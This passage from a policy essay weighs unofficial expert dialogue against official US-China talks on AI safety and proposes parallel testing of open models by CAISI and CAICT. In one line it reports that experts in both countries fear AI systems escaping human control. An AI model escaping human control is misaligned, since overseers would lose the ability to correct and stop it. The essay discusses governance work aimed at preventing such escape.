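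Starting with Track 2 would leave the early work to experts who do not represent their governments. Such experts have agreed before. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected public statements from both countries and found that experts in each worried about systems that escape human control. In 2023, Chinese and Western scientists jointly proposed that developers show regulators, before deployment, that their most advanced systems would not cross agreed red lines. Neither government has made this a general requirement.

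Unofficial experts can agree on such principles because they do not have to carry them out, but they cannot grant access to a model or lift an export control. The Singapore meeting showed another limit, because American officials treated a request made there as if it came from the Chinese state. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues for official talks because Chinese participants need a signal from senior leaders that Beijing wants them to engage.

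Chan's own proposal, "selective sharing", would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and then expand. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua called for regular discussions between officials and technical experts. Asia Society's analysts expect that a mix of technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures will take at least one to two years to emerge. They wrote in July that American officials, including CAISI's, had not yet engaged seriously with China's safety community, although members of an American delegation attended CnAISDA's meeting in Shanghai that month.

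The most practical first step would be to exchange methods and run parallel tests on one or two open models, under an official mandate. Engineers from CAISI and CAICT could do this without involving BAAI and without access to Mythos or any classified material. If they could not get their scores to agree on a model that both had downloaded, exchanging scores for models that only one institute could access would be of little use.
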